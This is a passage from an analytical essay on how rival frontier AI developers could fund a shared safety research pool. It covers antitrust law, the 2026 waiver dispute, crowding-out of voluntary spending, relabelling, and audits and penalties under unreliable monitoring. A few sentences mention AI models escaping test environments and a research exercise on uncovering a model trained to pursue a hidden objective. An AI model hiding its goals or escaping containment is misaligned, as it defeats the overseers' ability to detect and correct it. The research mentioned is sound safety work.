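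These agreements also do not show what developers would do without government involvement. The White House asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves, and it had shown in June that it was willing to restrict a developer's models. Like the electric utilities that founded EPRI, AI developers may be cooperating partly to influence or avoid rules that Congress has not yet written.

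The developers have agreed quickly on principles and deadlines, and some have given modest sums to research they do not control. A large pool would require them to keep paying after public attention moved on and while some rivals paid nothing. So far, the only recurring payments among them are the Forum's membership fees, which support a small organisation rather than a large research programme.

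## What competition law lets rival developers agree

A larger safety pool would need some way to penalise members that stop paying and rivals that never join. A government can do this by law. Rival developers that try it themselves risk breaking competition law, because cartels also use fines, refusals to deal and exclusion to punish firms that don't cooperate.

The US Supreme Court ruled on such a scheme in 1941. The Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of dress and textile makers, refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of its members' designs. It audited members' books, held its own trials and fined members who supplied a banned shop. The Court held the boycott illegal, despite the Guild's defence that it was only fighting piracy, and objected that the Guild was acting as "an extra-governmental agency".

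Delegation doesn't avoid this problem, because five developers that appoint a manager and promise to follow its decisions have still made an agreement with one another. Courts also generally won't enforce a promise that breaks antitrust law, though they would probably let a lawful research fund keep the deposit of a member that failed to pay.

### Outright bans and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some agreements per se, meaning without asking whether they did harm. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the damage. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that most joint safety work, such as testing one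 another's models or sharing incident reports, would probably survive this test.

Under the rule of reason, a court cannot approve an agreement just because it makes the public safer. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that courts applying the rule must assess an agreement's effects on competition and cannot accept the argument that competition itself is harmful. Developers defending a pool would therefore do better to argue that shared research avoids duplicated costs or gives customers better products.

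The Justice Department, the FTC and state attorneys general can all bring cases, and so can private plaintiffs, who collect three times their losses if they win. Suppose each member of the full five-firm pool has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing a lawsuit that costs it $3.2 billion after damages are tripled. The expected cost is $320 million a year, which equals the firm's entire gain from the full pool compared with separate choices. A developer might therefore stay out even if it expected to win most such cases.

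### What the research statute protects

Congress reduced this risk for joint research in 1984, three years before the chip makers founded SEMATECH. It later extended the law, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, to joint production and standard-setting. Under the Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to a contract for a joint venture that runs experiments, tests models or exchanges research information. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a winning plaintiff can recover only its actual losses. In the example above, that would cut the expected cost from $320 million a year to about $107 million.

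The Act does not protect exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales that the research doesn't reasonably require, or agreements that divide markets or restrict how members sell their products. Felstead (2026) therefore concludes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that developers could not rely on the Act to protect an agreement to pause development.

The Act protects a standards body but not the companies that take part in it. To qualify, the body must be open, balance the interests of those affected and offer a way to appeal. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have to meet these conditions, and its three founders would still face ordinary antitrust law.

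### Federal guidance and advance review

Until recently, competitors could also consult guidelines that the two federal agencies issued in 2000. These set out "safety zones" where the agencies would presume a collaboration lawful. One zone covered partners with a combined market share of no more than 20 per cent. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it. If all five firms in the model did comparable research, two of them could have used that zone, but a pool of three would not have qualified because only two independent rivals would have remained.

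The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were out of date. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. In March 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the department was working on clearer guidance (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). That autumn his successor, Stanley Woodward, was reportedly considering guidance specifically on AI safety.

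Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Woodward has pointed to a 2014 statement on cybersecurity as a template. The agencies said in that statement that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Warnings about a flaw in an AI model are similar to that information, but plans for training or releasing the next model are much closer to what cartels exchange.

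A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a particular plan. The department may say that it does not currently intend to challenge the plan, refuse to state its intentions, or say that it might bring a case. In 2020 it cleared a proposal by several drug companies to share information about factories that could make COVID-19 antibody treatments. A favourable letter does not bind the states or private plaintiffs, though courts may give some weight to the government's view.

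### Which parts of a pool carry the most risk

| Part of the pool | Risk under US law | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly funded research body | Low | Members also discuss prices or product plans |
| Shared test results | Low to moderate | Results reveal unreleased products or launch dates |
| Agreed minimum spend | Moderate | It covers each firm's own budget and leaves less for products |
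| Exclusion of non-members | Moderate to high | Outsiders cannot compete without what members withhold |
| Agreed limit on development speed | High | Rivals set the limit themselves and no law requires it |

*A judgement from general legal principles; there is little case law on AI safety agreements.*

A fund that pays outside scientists and publishes their work leaves its members free to compete on everything else. But the members could not agree on prices to protect their contributions. Felstead warns that courts could condemn developers outright for promising not to undercut one another, even if they meant to keep money available for safety.

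Shared testing becomes riskier when it involves unreleased models, because a rival with access could learn what a developer plans to release and when. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on those already public. A neutral laboratory could reduce the risk by testing unreleased models itself and telling other developers only what they needed to know about the danger.

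An agreed minimum for safety spending is easiest to defend as a membership fee for a joint project. A minimum that applies to each developer's internal budget is harder to defend, because the extra computing power for safety must come from capability research or from serving customers. If rivals agreed on which of these to cut, a court could see the safety target as a limit on output.

Exclusion is not always illegal. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that a buying cooperative's expulsion of an office-supply shop was automatically illegal only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete. This is a problem for a safety pool, because the threat of exclusion keeps firms in only if the members can withhold something valuable. The more outsiders need it, the more likely a court is to find the exclusion illegal.

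The same law limits how customers can help. A bank can decide on its own to buy AI services only from members of the pool, but competing banks that agree to do so together may be organising a boycott.

An agreed limit on development speed carries the most legal risk, though the amount depends on how the pause is arranged. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and Jide Alaga described four ways to pause development, and Felstead assesses each of them. A developer that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so it faces little risk. A contract under which all developers pause when one model fails a test could count as an illegal restriction on output. If a common auditor triggers the pause, the developers have a somewhat better argument for review under the rule of reason. If the pause is required by law, developers don't violate antitrust law by complying.

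Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, written for the law firm's clients, similarly says that rivals are in a much better position if they invest jointly in safety research but each set their own development timelines than if they agree to slow down. A promise to pay into a safety pool is therefore easier to defend than a promise to slow development.

### European rules

European Union law also bans agreements that restrict competition. It makes an exception for those that bring technical or economic progress and pass a fair share of the benefit to consumers, provided the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements. Competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25 per cent, so large developers might have to justify a pool case by case.

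The European Commission has also punished rivals for limiting a technology that protected the public. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. A safety pool could face similar penalties if members treated its minimum standard as a maximum.

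Some safety work in the EU needs no agreement between rivals because the law already requires it. The AI Act obliges each developer of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents.

### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He wanted developers to coordinate on more than testing, and according to Holland & Knight, his proposals could extend to limits on the computing power used in training and on the use of AI to improve AI. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes him as saying the government could help by mediating the discussions.

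Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver for their joint safety work, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions conflict less than they appear to, because Lehane was talking about cooperation on safety, much of which existing law allows, while Amodei also wanted to coordinate the pace of development. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a slowdown.

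Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He argued that regulation would make it harder for new competitors to enter while the exemption let established companies coordinate (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

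Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies this argument to Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators permanent access to developers' work. Anthropic promised to admit them voluntarily and wanted governments to require the same of its competitors. Such a requirement would remove the disadvantage of bearing the cost alone, and the cost may hurt smaller rivals more than Anthropic.

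The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, though hostile to his plan, quotes Amodei as saying that regulation works best because it covers companies that won't cooperate voluntarily. Regulation is also the usual answer to free riding. Established companies can gain from a rule that also reduces a real danger, so their interest in it doesn't settle whether it is justified. Ferguson's suspicion applies more to closed groups and agreed limits on the speed of development than to a research fund that publishes its results, since newcomers could use those results for free.

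Officials from both parties doubt that ordinary safety work needs an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Woodward offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that developers have more room to cooperate than the dispute suggests.

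Despite these assurances, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky. The plaintiffs would still have to prove these allegations, but the suit gives developers a reason not to ask for permission in public.

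### What a supervised exemption would change

Congress could pass an exemption that stops private lawsuits, which agency guidance cannot do. It passed one for companies that share information about cyber threats, as part of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for the risks of frontier AI models. According to Felstead, the bill would protect the exchange of information and assistance, and let the Justice Department and FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. As drafted, it would not clearly protect fines or the exclusion of non-members.

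Felstead also suggests amending the research statute to allow agreed pauses but not a general slowdown. Developers could limit output only in response to a specific danger, through a process that was transparent, temporary and open to review.

Two Supreme Court cases about the New York Stock Exchange suggest that a private AI safety body would face less risk of antitrust liability if a public agency could examine and overturn its penalties. In 1963 the Court held the exchange liable for making its members cut their telephone lines to a Texas dealer without a hearing. No federal agency could review the exchange's decision. In 1975 the Court allowed the exchange to fix its members' commissions because the SEC had the power to review them.

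Public supervision could also answer part of Ferguson's objection, because the agency could require the pool to admit small developers on fair terms, charge them in proportion to their benefit and ban discussion of prices and launch dates at its meetings. But the agency would need enough staff and independence to refuse what the largest members wanted, and it would risk capture like any other regulator.

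An exemption would not itself make any developer pay into the pool. In the five-firm model, it would help only if the members used it to impose a penalty larger than the $300 million a year that a firm gains by leaving the full pool. A law that made every developer pay would not depend on members penalising each other, and developers can lawfully lobby for it together. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which proposed AI legislation, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The proposal includes a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, which would bind Anthropic's competitors whether or not they agreed to it.

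## What weak verification does to each design

A law that makes every developer pay removes the option of refusing, but someone still has to verify that each firm has paid and that its payment added to safety. An agreement between developers requires the same checks. A fund can confirm a cash payment from its bank statement, but donated computing time or staff time is harder to value, and outsiders can rarely see how much a company spends on safety internally. It is harder still to tell whether any of the money made an AI system safer.

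### Payments that are not cash

Contributions in kind can be hard to verify, as a recent set of pledges unconnected with AI safety illustrates. On 8 October 2026 the White House announced that eleven technology companies had pledged $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to apply AI to scientific research. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. The companies promised computing credits and software tools, not cash. According to The Vanguard USA, the White House gave no overall delivery period and did not explain how the dollar values were calculated.

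MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* reports that Amazon's cloud business will provide up to $50 million in credits, but spread over three years, which is at most about $17 million a year. Even so, FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* described the companies as "putting more money into" the programme. In July the Department of Energy (2026) had announced more than $800 million of support for the same programme, made up of credits, access to AI models, expertise and direct funding.

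A computing credit can cost the giver much less than its list price. Suppose a firm owes the safety pool $500 million and pays in credits at list price, using machines that would otherwise have stood idle and that cost $150 million to run. The firm has given up only $150 million, and the pool has gained $500 million only if its researchers would have bought that much computing power at list price. Credits can also bring the giver new business. *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) cites an industry executive who says companies contribute to the programme in the hope of later revenue. The pool could limit these problems by accepting only computing power it would have bought anyway and crediting it at the lowest open-market price.

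### When a levy replaces voluntary spending

Even a cash payment into the pool may not raise total safety spending, because the developer may cut its own safety work to offset the payment. Economic theory predicts that this displacement will be complete under some conditions. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) proved in *On the private provision of public goods* that a small transfer of wealth among people who already contribute to a public good leaves the total unchanged. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* that the transfer must involve only contributors, and none of them may lose more than they had been giving.

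The proof is short. A contributor with wealth w, whose fellow contributors give a total of R, can treat w + R as one sum to divide between the public good and everything else. The total it prefers, G, therefore depends only on w + R. If richer contributors want more of the public good, the relationship also works in reverse, so each contributor's w + R is some function h of G. Adding these up over c contributors, whose combined wealth is W, gives

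W + (c − 1)G = h₁(G) + h₂(G) + … + h_c(G)

Only the combined wealth appears in this equation, so moving money from one contributor to another can't change G. The contributor who gains money gives more, and the one who loses it gives less by the same amount.

A small levy has the same effect when the money goes into a pool that firms already support. If an authority charges each of the five identical firms $15 million, each cuts its voluntary payment from $20 million to $5 million and the pool stays at $100 million. If the levy is $500 million per firm, each firm can cut only the $20 million it was paying voluntarily. The pool then rises to $2,500 million, which is $100 million less than if the voluntary payments had continued. The theorem is therefore an objection mainly to small levies.

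When stakes are unequal, a levy can change who pays without making anyone safer. In the earlier example, the firm with the most at stake pays for the whole voluntary pool of $324 million. If an authority collects $50 million from each of the other four, that firm cuts its own payment to $124 million and the pool stays the same size. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the four were not contributors. In general, taxing non-contributors raises the total somewhat, because it leaves the contributors better off and they spend part of the gain on the public good. The five-firm model leaves out this effect because in it a firm's benefit from safety doesn't depend on its wealth.

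People offset less of a forced contribution than the theory predicts. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, put students in groups of three and gave each one seven tokens to keep or contribute. Players who cared only about their own earnings should have given three tokens each. Some groups had to give at least two tokens each, a "tax" that should have made no difference to how much they gave in total. Average contributions were 0.57 tokens higher with the tax, so players had offset 71.5 per cent of it. In the last round that each group played together, they offset 84 per cent. Andreoni also cites studies of real charities and public radio, in which private giving fell by only 5 to 28 per cent of the amount the government gave.

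Andreoni suggests that people get some private satisfaction from giving, which a tax doesn't replace. A company may gain goodwill from its contributions, but its directors have to justify them to shareholders, so it might fit the theory better than a radio listener does. Uncertainty makes displacement harder to predict, and Barbieri and Malueg show that it can be less than, equal to or more than one for one when contributors have private information.

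The larger risk is that a developer will cut safety work that was never part of the pool. Suppose a firm spends $300 million a year on its own safety work and cuts this to $100 million once it has to pay $500 million into the pool. The accounts show the full $500 million contribution, but total safety spending has risen by only $300 million. The cut may do no harm if the firm has dropped tests that the pool now runs for everyone, but it is dangerous if the firm has dismissed the people who kept its models from escaping their test environments. As with SEMATECH's members, the spending figures alone don't show which kind of work was cut.

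### Relabelling ordinary work as safety work

A pool could guard against displacement by requiring each member to keep up its own safety spending. Members could then meet the requirement by relabelling ordinary spending as safety spending. In Gan's reference case, a lab could raise safety to a third of its research by moving about 13 points of its computing power from capability work. It could also leave every project unchanged and call those 13 points safety research.

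Tax authorities have long faced a similar problem. China cuts the corporate tax rate from 25 to 15 per cent for approved high-technology firms that spend enough on research. From 2008 the minimum was 3 per cent of sales for large firms, 4 per cent for medium-sized ones and 6 per cent for small ones. A firm just below its threshold could save a great deal of tax by reporting slightly more research spending. In a 2021 paper in the *American Economic Review*, Zhao Chen and three co-authors found that many firms reported spending just above the threshold. These firms' other administrative costs fell at the same point, which suggests that they had relabelled some of those costs as research. They estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2 per cent of reported research spending.

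Real research also increased under the Chinese scheme. In the five-firm model, if each firm relabelled 24.2 per cent of its $500 million contribution, the real pool would be about $1,895 million, and each firm would net about $492 million, down from $500 million with no relabelling. The loss is small because the last dollars in the pool are worth little more than they cost. But a firm that can relabel a quarter of its contribution without being caught may relabel more. If all five relabelled 90 per cent, each would net about $266 million.

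Chen and co-authors also found that where relabelling is common, a threshold works better than a tax credit on every dollar of research. A credit rewards each relabelled dollar, while a threshold gives no further reward to a firm that has already reached it. This counts against agreements that match whatever a developer reports spending on its own safety. Matching cash payments into a common pool would avoid the problem.

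Developers can also interpret a target so loosely that nobody can tell whether they have met it. In 2023, for example, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of its secured computing power, over four years, to alignment research. In May 2024 the leaders of the team responsible for this work left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

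*Fortune*'s sources also said that OpenAI had never made clear how it would calculate the 20 per cent. It might have meant an equal amount each year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. The four years end in July 2027, so under the second reading the company could have provided little in 2024 without breaking its promise. To check the pledge, an outsider would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much has since gone to alignment research and which projects the company counts. The parties to a negotiated agreement would need to settle all of this before signing.

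### Audits and penalties

A firm that withholds its 500 from the full pool gains 394 that year. If inspectors catch a share p of evasions and impose a penalty F, cheating stops being profitable when

p × F > 394

If one evasion in ten is caught, the penalty must exceed $3,940 million, almost eight years' contributions. With rivalry, it must exceed $8,940 million. *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement* (Sousa, 2010) found in a laboratory test that sanctions did not promote cooperation when they were unlikely to be enforced.

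The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that a government could save on policing by catching few offenders and fining them heavily. This would be expensive for a group of rivals because, without a court or regulator to collect the fine, each firm would have to leave $3,940 million with a third party. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a deposit that earned no interest would cost each firm $394 million a year, more than the $320 million a year it gains from the full pool. If everyone could see every missed payment, a deposit of slightly more than $394 million would be enough and would cost about $39 million a year.

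Inspectors can also fine honest firms by mistake. An honest firm that expects to pay fines anyway has less to lose by cheating, so deterrence depends on how much cheating raises the chance of a fine. If inspectors catch 10 per cent of evasions but also fine 2 per cent of honest firms each year, the penalty must exceed $394 million/(0.10 − 0.02), or about $4,925 million. An honest firm would then expect to lose about $99 million a year. If inspectors wrongly fined more than about 4.5 per cent of honest firms, every firm would be better off without the agreement. The fund could share the fines among the other members. This would cancel out the average loss, but each member would then profit from accusing its rivals.

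### When rivals cannot be sure who cheated

Without an outside authority, five patient firms could sustain the full pool by threatening to end it, provided each could see at once who had paid. Suppose instead that they have to rely on a yearly audit that sometimes makes mistakes. In 5 per cent of years, it reports cheating when everyone has paid. Any such report ends cooperation for good, and each firm then nets 180 a year. Each firm values a dollar next year at 0.9 times a dollar today, so a permanent return to separate choices is worth 180/(1 − 0.9), or 1,800. The value today of an agreement that is still running, V, is then

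V = 500 + 0.9 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 1,800)

This gives a V of about 4,007, equivalent to a steady net gain of about 401 a year for each firm. Without false alarms the gain would be 500, so they reduce it by about a fifth even though nobody ever cheats. The agreement has only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten years.

If a firm withholds its payment, it gains 394 at once but raises the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to p. It keeps paying as long as

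394 ≤ 0.9 × (p − 0.05) × (4,007 − 1,800)

This holds when p, the chance that the audit catches evasion, is at least about 25 per cent. With rivalry, p must be at least about 41 per cent. If the rate of false alarms doubles to 10 per cent, p must be at least 36 per cent even without rivalry, and each firm's average net gain drops to about 348.

Edward Green and Robert Porter set out the same logic for cartels in 1984. Members of their cartel see only the market price, which may fall because a member secretly sold more than its quota or because demand was weak. In their model no member cheats, and everyone can work this out. The members must still respond to a low price with a price war, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

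Price wars in Green and Porter's model end after a time, and safety contributors could also resume payments after a suspension. If each alarm suspended the five-firm agreement for five years instead of permanently, the average net gain would rise to about 450 a year. But a five-year suspension is a weaker punishment, so the firms could rely on it only if the audit caught at least about 45 per cent of evasions.

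These calculations assume that all five firms see the same report. In practice one developer might hear a rumour from a rival's former employee while another sees only the rival's published accounts, so they could disagree about whether to stop paying. They could also investigate before acting, which would reduce false alarms but give a cheat more time.

### Punishment under noisy observation

*Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) reports an experiment with 339 students in groups of three, some of which allowed members to punish one another directly. In each of 50 rounds, each member either kept 20 tokens or contributed them all, which earned every member of the group 10 points. In half of the conditions, each contribution had a 10 per cent chance of appearing in the public record as no contribution. Where punishment was allowed, a member could spend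 one point to take three from another member, or six in the severest version.

| | Contribution, accurate records | Net earnings, accurate records | Contribution, unreliable records | Net earnings, unreliable records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.59 | 22.80 | 4.04 | 22.02 |
| Standard punishment | 12.40 | 23.66 | 9.60 | 19.10 |
| Severe punishment | 17.61 | 25.45 | 16.04 | 23.48 |

*Average tokens contributed and points earned per player in each round, as reported by Ambrus and Greiner.*

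When records were unreliable, standard punishment more than doubled contributions but did not raise earnings. Earnings were lower than with no punishment, though the difference was not statistically significant in a direct comparison of the groups. Players who were punished after contributing were less likely to contribute in the next round. Severe punishment brought contributions close to the maximum, but players kept using it throughout the 50 rounds, and its cost offset most of the benefit.

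People also punish when their evidence is poor. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) had groups of four play ten rounds. Each player received reports of the others' contributions that were accurate always, 90 per cent of the time or half the time. Players punished more as the reports got worse, although the researchers had expected them to punish less. Groups achieved 56 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation with accurate reports, but 10 per cent with reports that were right half the time. Groups that received the same bad reports but could not punish achieved 44 per cent, calculated from contributions of 8.8 out of 20 units per player.

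The quality of information therefore affects whether a pool should have penalties at all. If evidence is no more reliable than a coin toss, a voluntary fund with no sanctions might do better than one whose members keep accusing one another. Unlike the students, developers would have lawyers and time to investigate, but they also have more to gain from damaging a competitor.

A central authority may handle monitoring errors better than rivals who punish each other. In *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error*, Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2017) let groups vote between punishing each other and paying for an automatic central system that fined anyone recorded as a free rider. When 10 per cent of contributions were reported incorrectly, earnings fell by about 12 per cent under the central system and about 20 per cent under mutual punishment. About half of the groups chose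 the central system when information was accurate, and about 70 per cent chose it when both systems made errors.

The central system in that experiment was a computer, which could not favour one player or come under pressure from another. A human authority did less well in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (Fischer, Grechenig and Meier, 2016), where one group member had the sole power to punish. This stopped the punishment of people who had cooperated, but it did not increase cooperation. In *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2015), groups cooperated more and earned more when a majority had to approve each punishment, even with unreliable records. Developers under a negotiated agreement could likewise let a committee decide on penalties, so that no firm could punish a rival on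 its own.

### Which design suffers most

Weak verification does the most damage to an agreement on the share of its own budget that each developer spends on safety. Each firm controls both the amount it reports as safety spending and the total used to calculate the share. Its rivals see neither, and a firm that suspects the others of relabelling other spending as safety has good reason to do the same. If suspicion spreads far enough, the five firms go back to setting their safety spending separately.

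An agreement on cash payments holds up much better under weak verification, because all the members can see the fund's bank account. They can also hold back each project's money until every share has arrived. The remaining weakness is the formula for dividing the bill. If shares depend on revenue or computing power, a firm can save money by understating either one, though tax records and suppliers' invoices make this harder than relabelling other research as safety research.

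A compulsory cash levy has the same advantage and can reach firms that would never have signed. Its problems are displacement and the conduct of the authority. An authority that spends $2,500 million a year could pay too much for computing power, favour well-connected laboratories or describe routine administration as research. In the five-firm model, the levy leaves firms better off than if each chose its spending separately, provided at least 46 per cent of the money is spent usefully. Below that share it leaves them worse off, even if it is perfectly enforced.

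An authority also has reason to overstate its own results, so someone else should check them. Greece's partners in the euro had a similar problem when they relied on the Greek government's own figures. A legislature could require outside scientists to review the authority's grants and publish their findings, and could let the levy expire unless legislators voted to renew it.

### Ways to see more, and what they cost

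The cheapest safeguard is to collect the money before the work begins. If each firm pays its yearly contribution into escrow, an account that a neutral party controls, nobody needs to chase late payments. Escrow and a deposit that a defaulter would also forfeit are enough to enforce payments into the fund, but they don't stop a developer from cutting safety work elsewhere.

Common accounting definitions would help with that. Members could agree, for example, that safety spending includes the salaries of people who study how to detect deception by AI models, but excludes customer support and ordinary software testing. Such definitions make relabelling easier to prove but can't eliminate it, as the Chinese case illustrates. They also become outdated, because next year's most useful safety work may not fit any existing category. Counting only work that a member publishes or delivers to the pool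 would be simpler, but a developer would then get no credit for securing its own models.

Auditors can test whether a firm has followed the definitions, but they have reason to be lenient if the firm chooses and pays them, as under the White House Accord. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, they assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely than the others to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. A safety pool could copy each of these steps at little cost. Auditing AI research would be harder than measuring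 pollution, however, because honest experts may disagree about whether a project concerns safety.

Evaluators who work permanently inside a developer, as Anthropic has promised to allow, could see more than a visiting auditor. They could track which teams received computing power, read internal reports and ask engineers what a project was for. Ten evaluators at each of the five firms would cost $50 million a year, or 2 per cent of the full pool, if each cost $1 million, Thomas's estimate for a good AI engineer. If the evaluators raised the share of evasions caught from 10 to 50 per cent, the penalty needed to deter evasion would fall from $3,940 million to $788 million.

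What these evaluators are allowed to examine matters as much as where they are based. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed.

Evaluators may also become too friendly with the people they watch. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every US nuclear plant and limits how long each may stay at one site. Even so, it failed to catch the corrosion at Davis-Besse in time. Evaluators might also hope for a job at the AI developer they evaluate, which would probably pay more than their current employer.

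Developers object that inspection exposes trade secrets. The objection is serious, because an evaluator who learns how one company trains its models could later work for another, and a small insight can be worth a lot in a close race. In the five-firm model, a developer would prefer to stay out if it expected leaked secrets to cost it more than the $320 million a year it gains from the full pool. But a company that has relabelled its spending would make the same objection, so the others can't simply accept it.

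Firms can protect trade secrets by revealing only what each check requires. To confirm a share of computing power, an evaluator needs records of how long each job ran and what type of work it was, but not the methods that made the model better. Evaluators could also report only whether a firm had met its target, and agree not to join a competitor for a year or two. Chemical companies had similar worries about the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty lets a site under inspection cover sensitive equipment and put away confidential papers, provided it makes every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concerns by other means. But limiting disclosure would also mean that rivals learn less from one another, as under Google's plan for confidential audits.

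Payment by results would avoid arguments about spending. A fund could plant a flaw in a model, as the Anthropic researchers did, and pay whoever developed a reliable way of finding it. Researchers would gain nothing by relabelling or inflating their costs. But they would concentrate on flaws that the fund knew how to plant, and might neglect dangers that nobody had yet imagined. Small laboratories would also need funding before they had a result to sell. The fund could not pay for averted catastrophes, because it could not count them. Payment by results suits well-defined tools better than exploratory research.

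Under shared liability, nobody would have to verify how much each developer had spent on safety, because rivals would have their own reason to look for danger. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest, each in proportion to its estimated riskiness. Friedman bases the idea on the funds that US states use to pay the customers of failed insurers. He argues that developers would then monitor one another, agree on safety practices and share alignment tools, because every accident they prevented at a rival would save them money.

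Friedman recognises that a firm might take more risks if others shared the cost. His cleanest remedy is to make the other firms pay only after the firm responsible has spent all its own money. He concedes that this could destroy a company close to a safety breakthrough, and suggests a lower threshold with loans as an alternative. He would also add an antitrust exemption to remove doubt about whether rivals could cooperate on safety.

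The formula for dividing the cost is a weak point. Friedman suggests using computing power, model size and AI revenue, which measure how large a developer is better than how careful it is. A firm that made its models much safer without shrinking would save little. A formula that rewarded safety would need information about safety practices, which would again have to be verified.

Rivals could also free ride on one another's inspections. Suppose one of the five firms has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $40 billion of damage beyond what it can pay. If the other four split that excess equally, each expects to lose $100 million a year. An inspection programme that cost $60 million a year and halved the chance of such damage would save each of them $50 million, so none would pay for it alone, although together they would save $200 million. US nuclear operators were similarly slow to inspect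 one another after Congress made them share the cost of accidents.

Friedman notes that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Developers could not pay for a disaster on that scale even together, so their potential losses would still be smaller than the harm. Shared liability also gives every developer a reason to play down a rival's failure after it happens, because all of them would have to pay if a court found the rival responsible.
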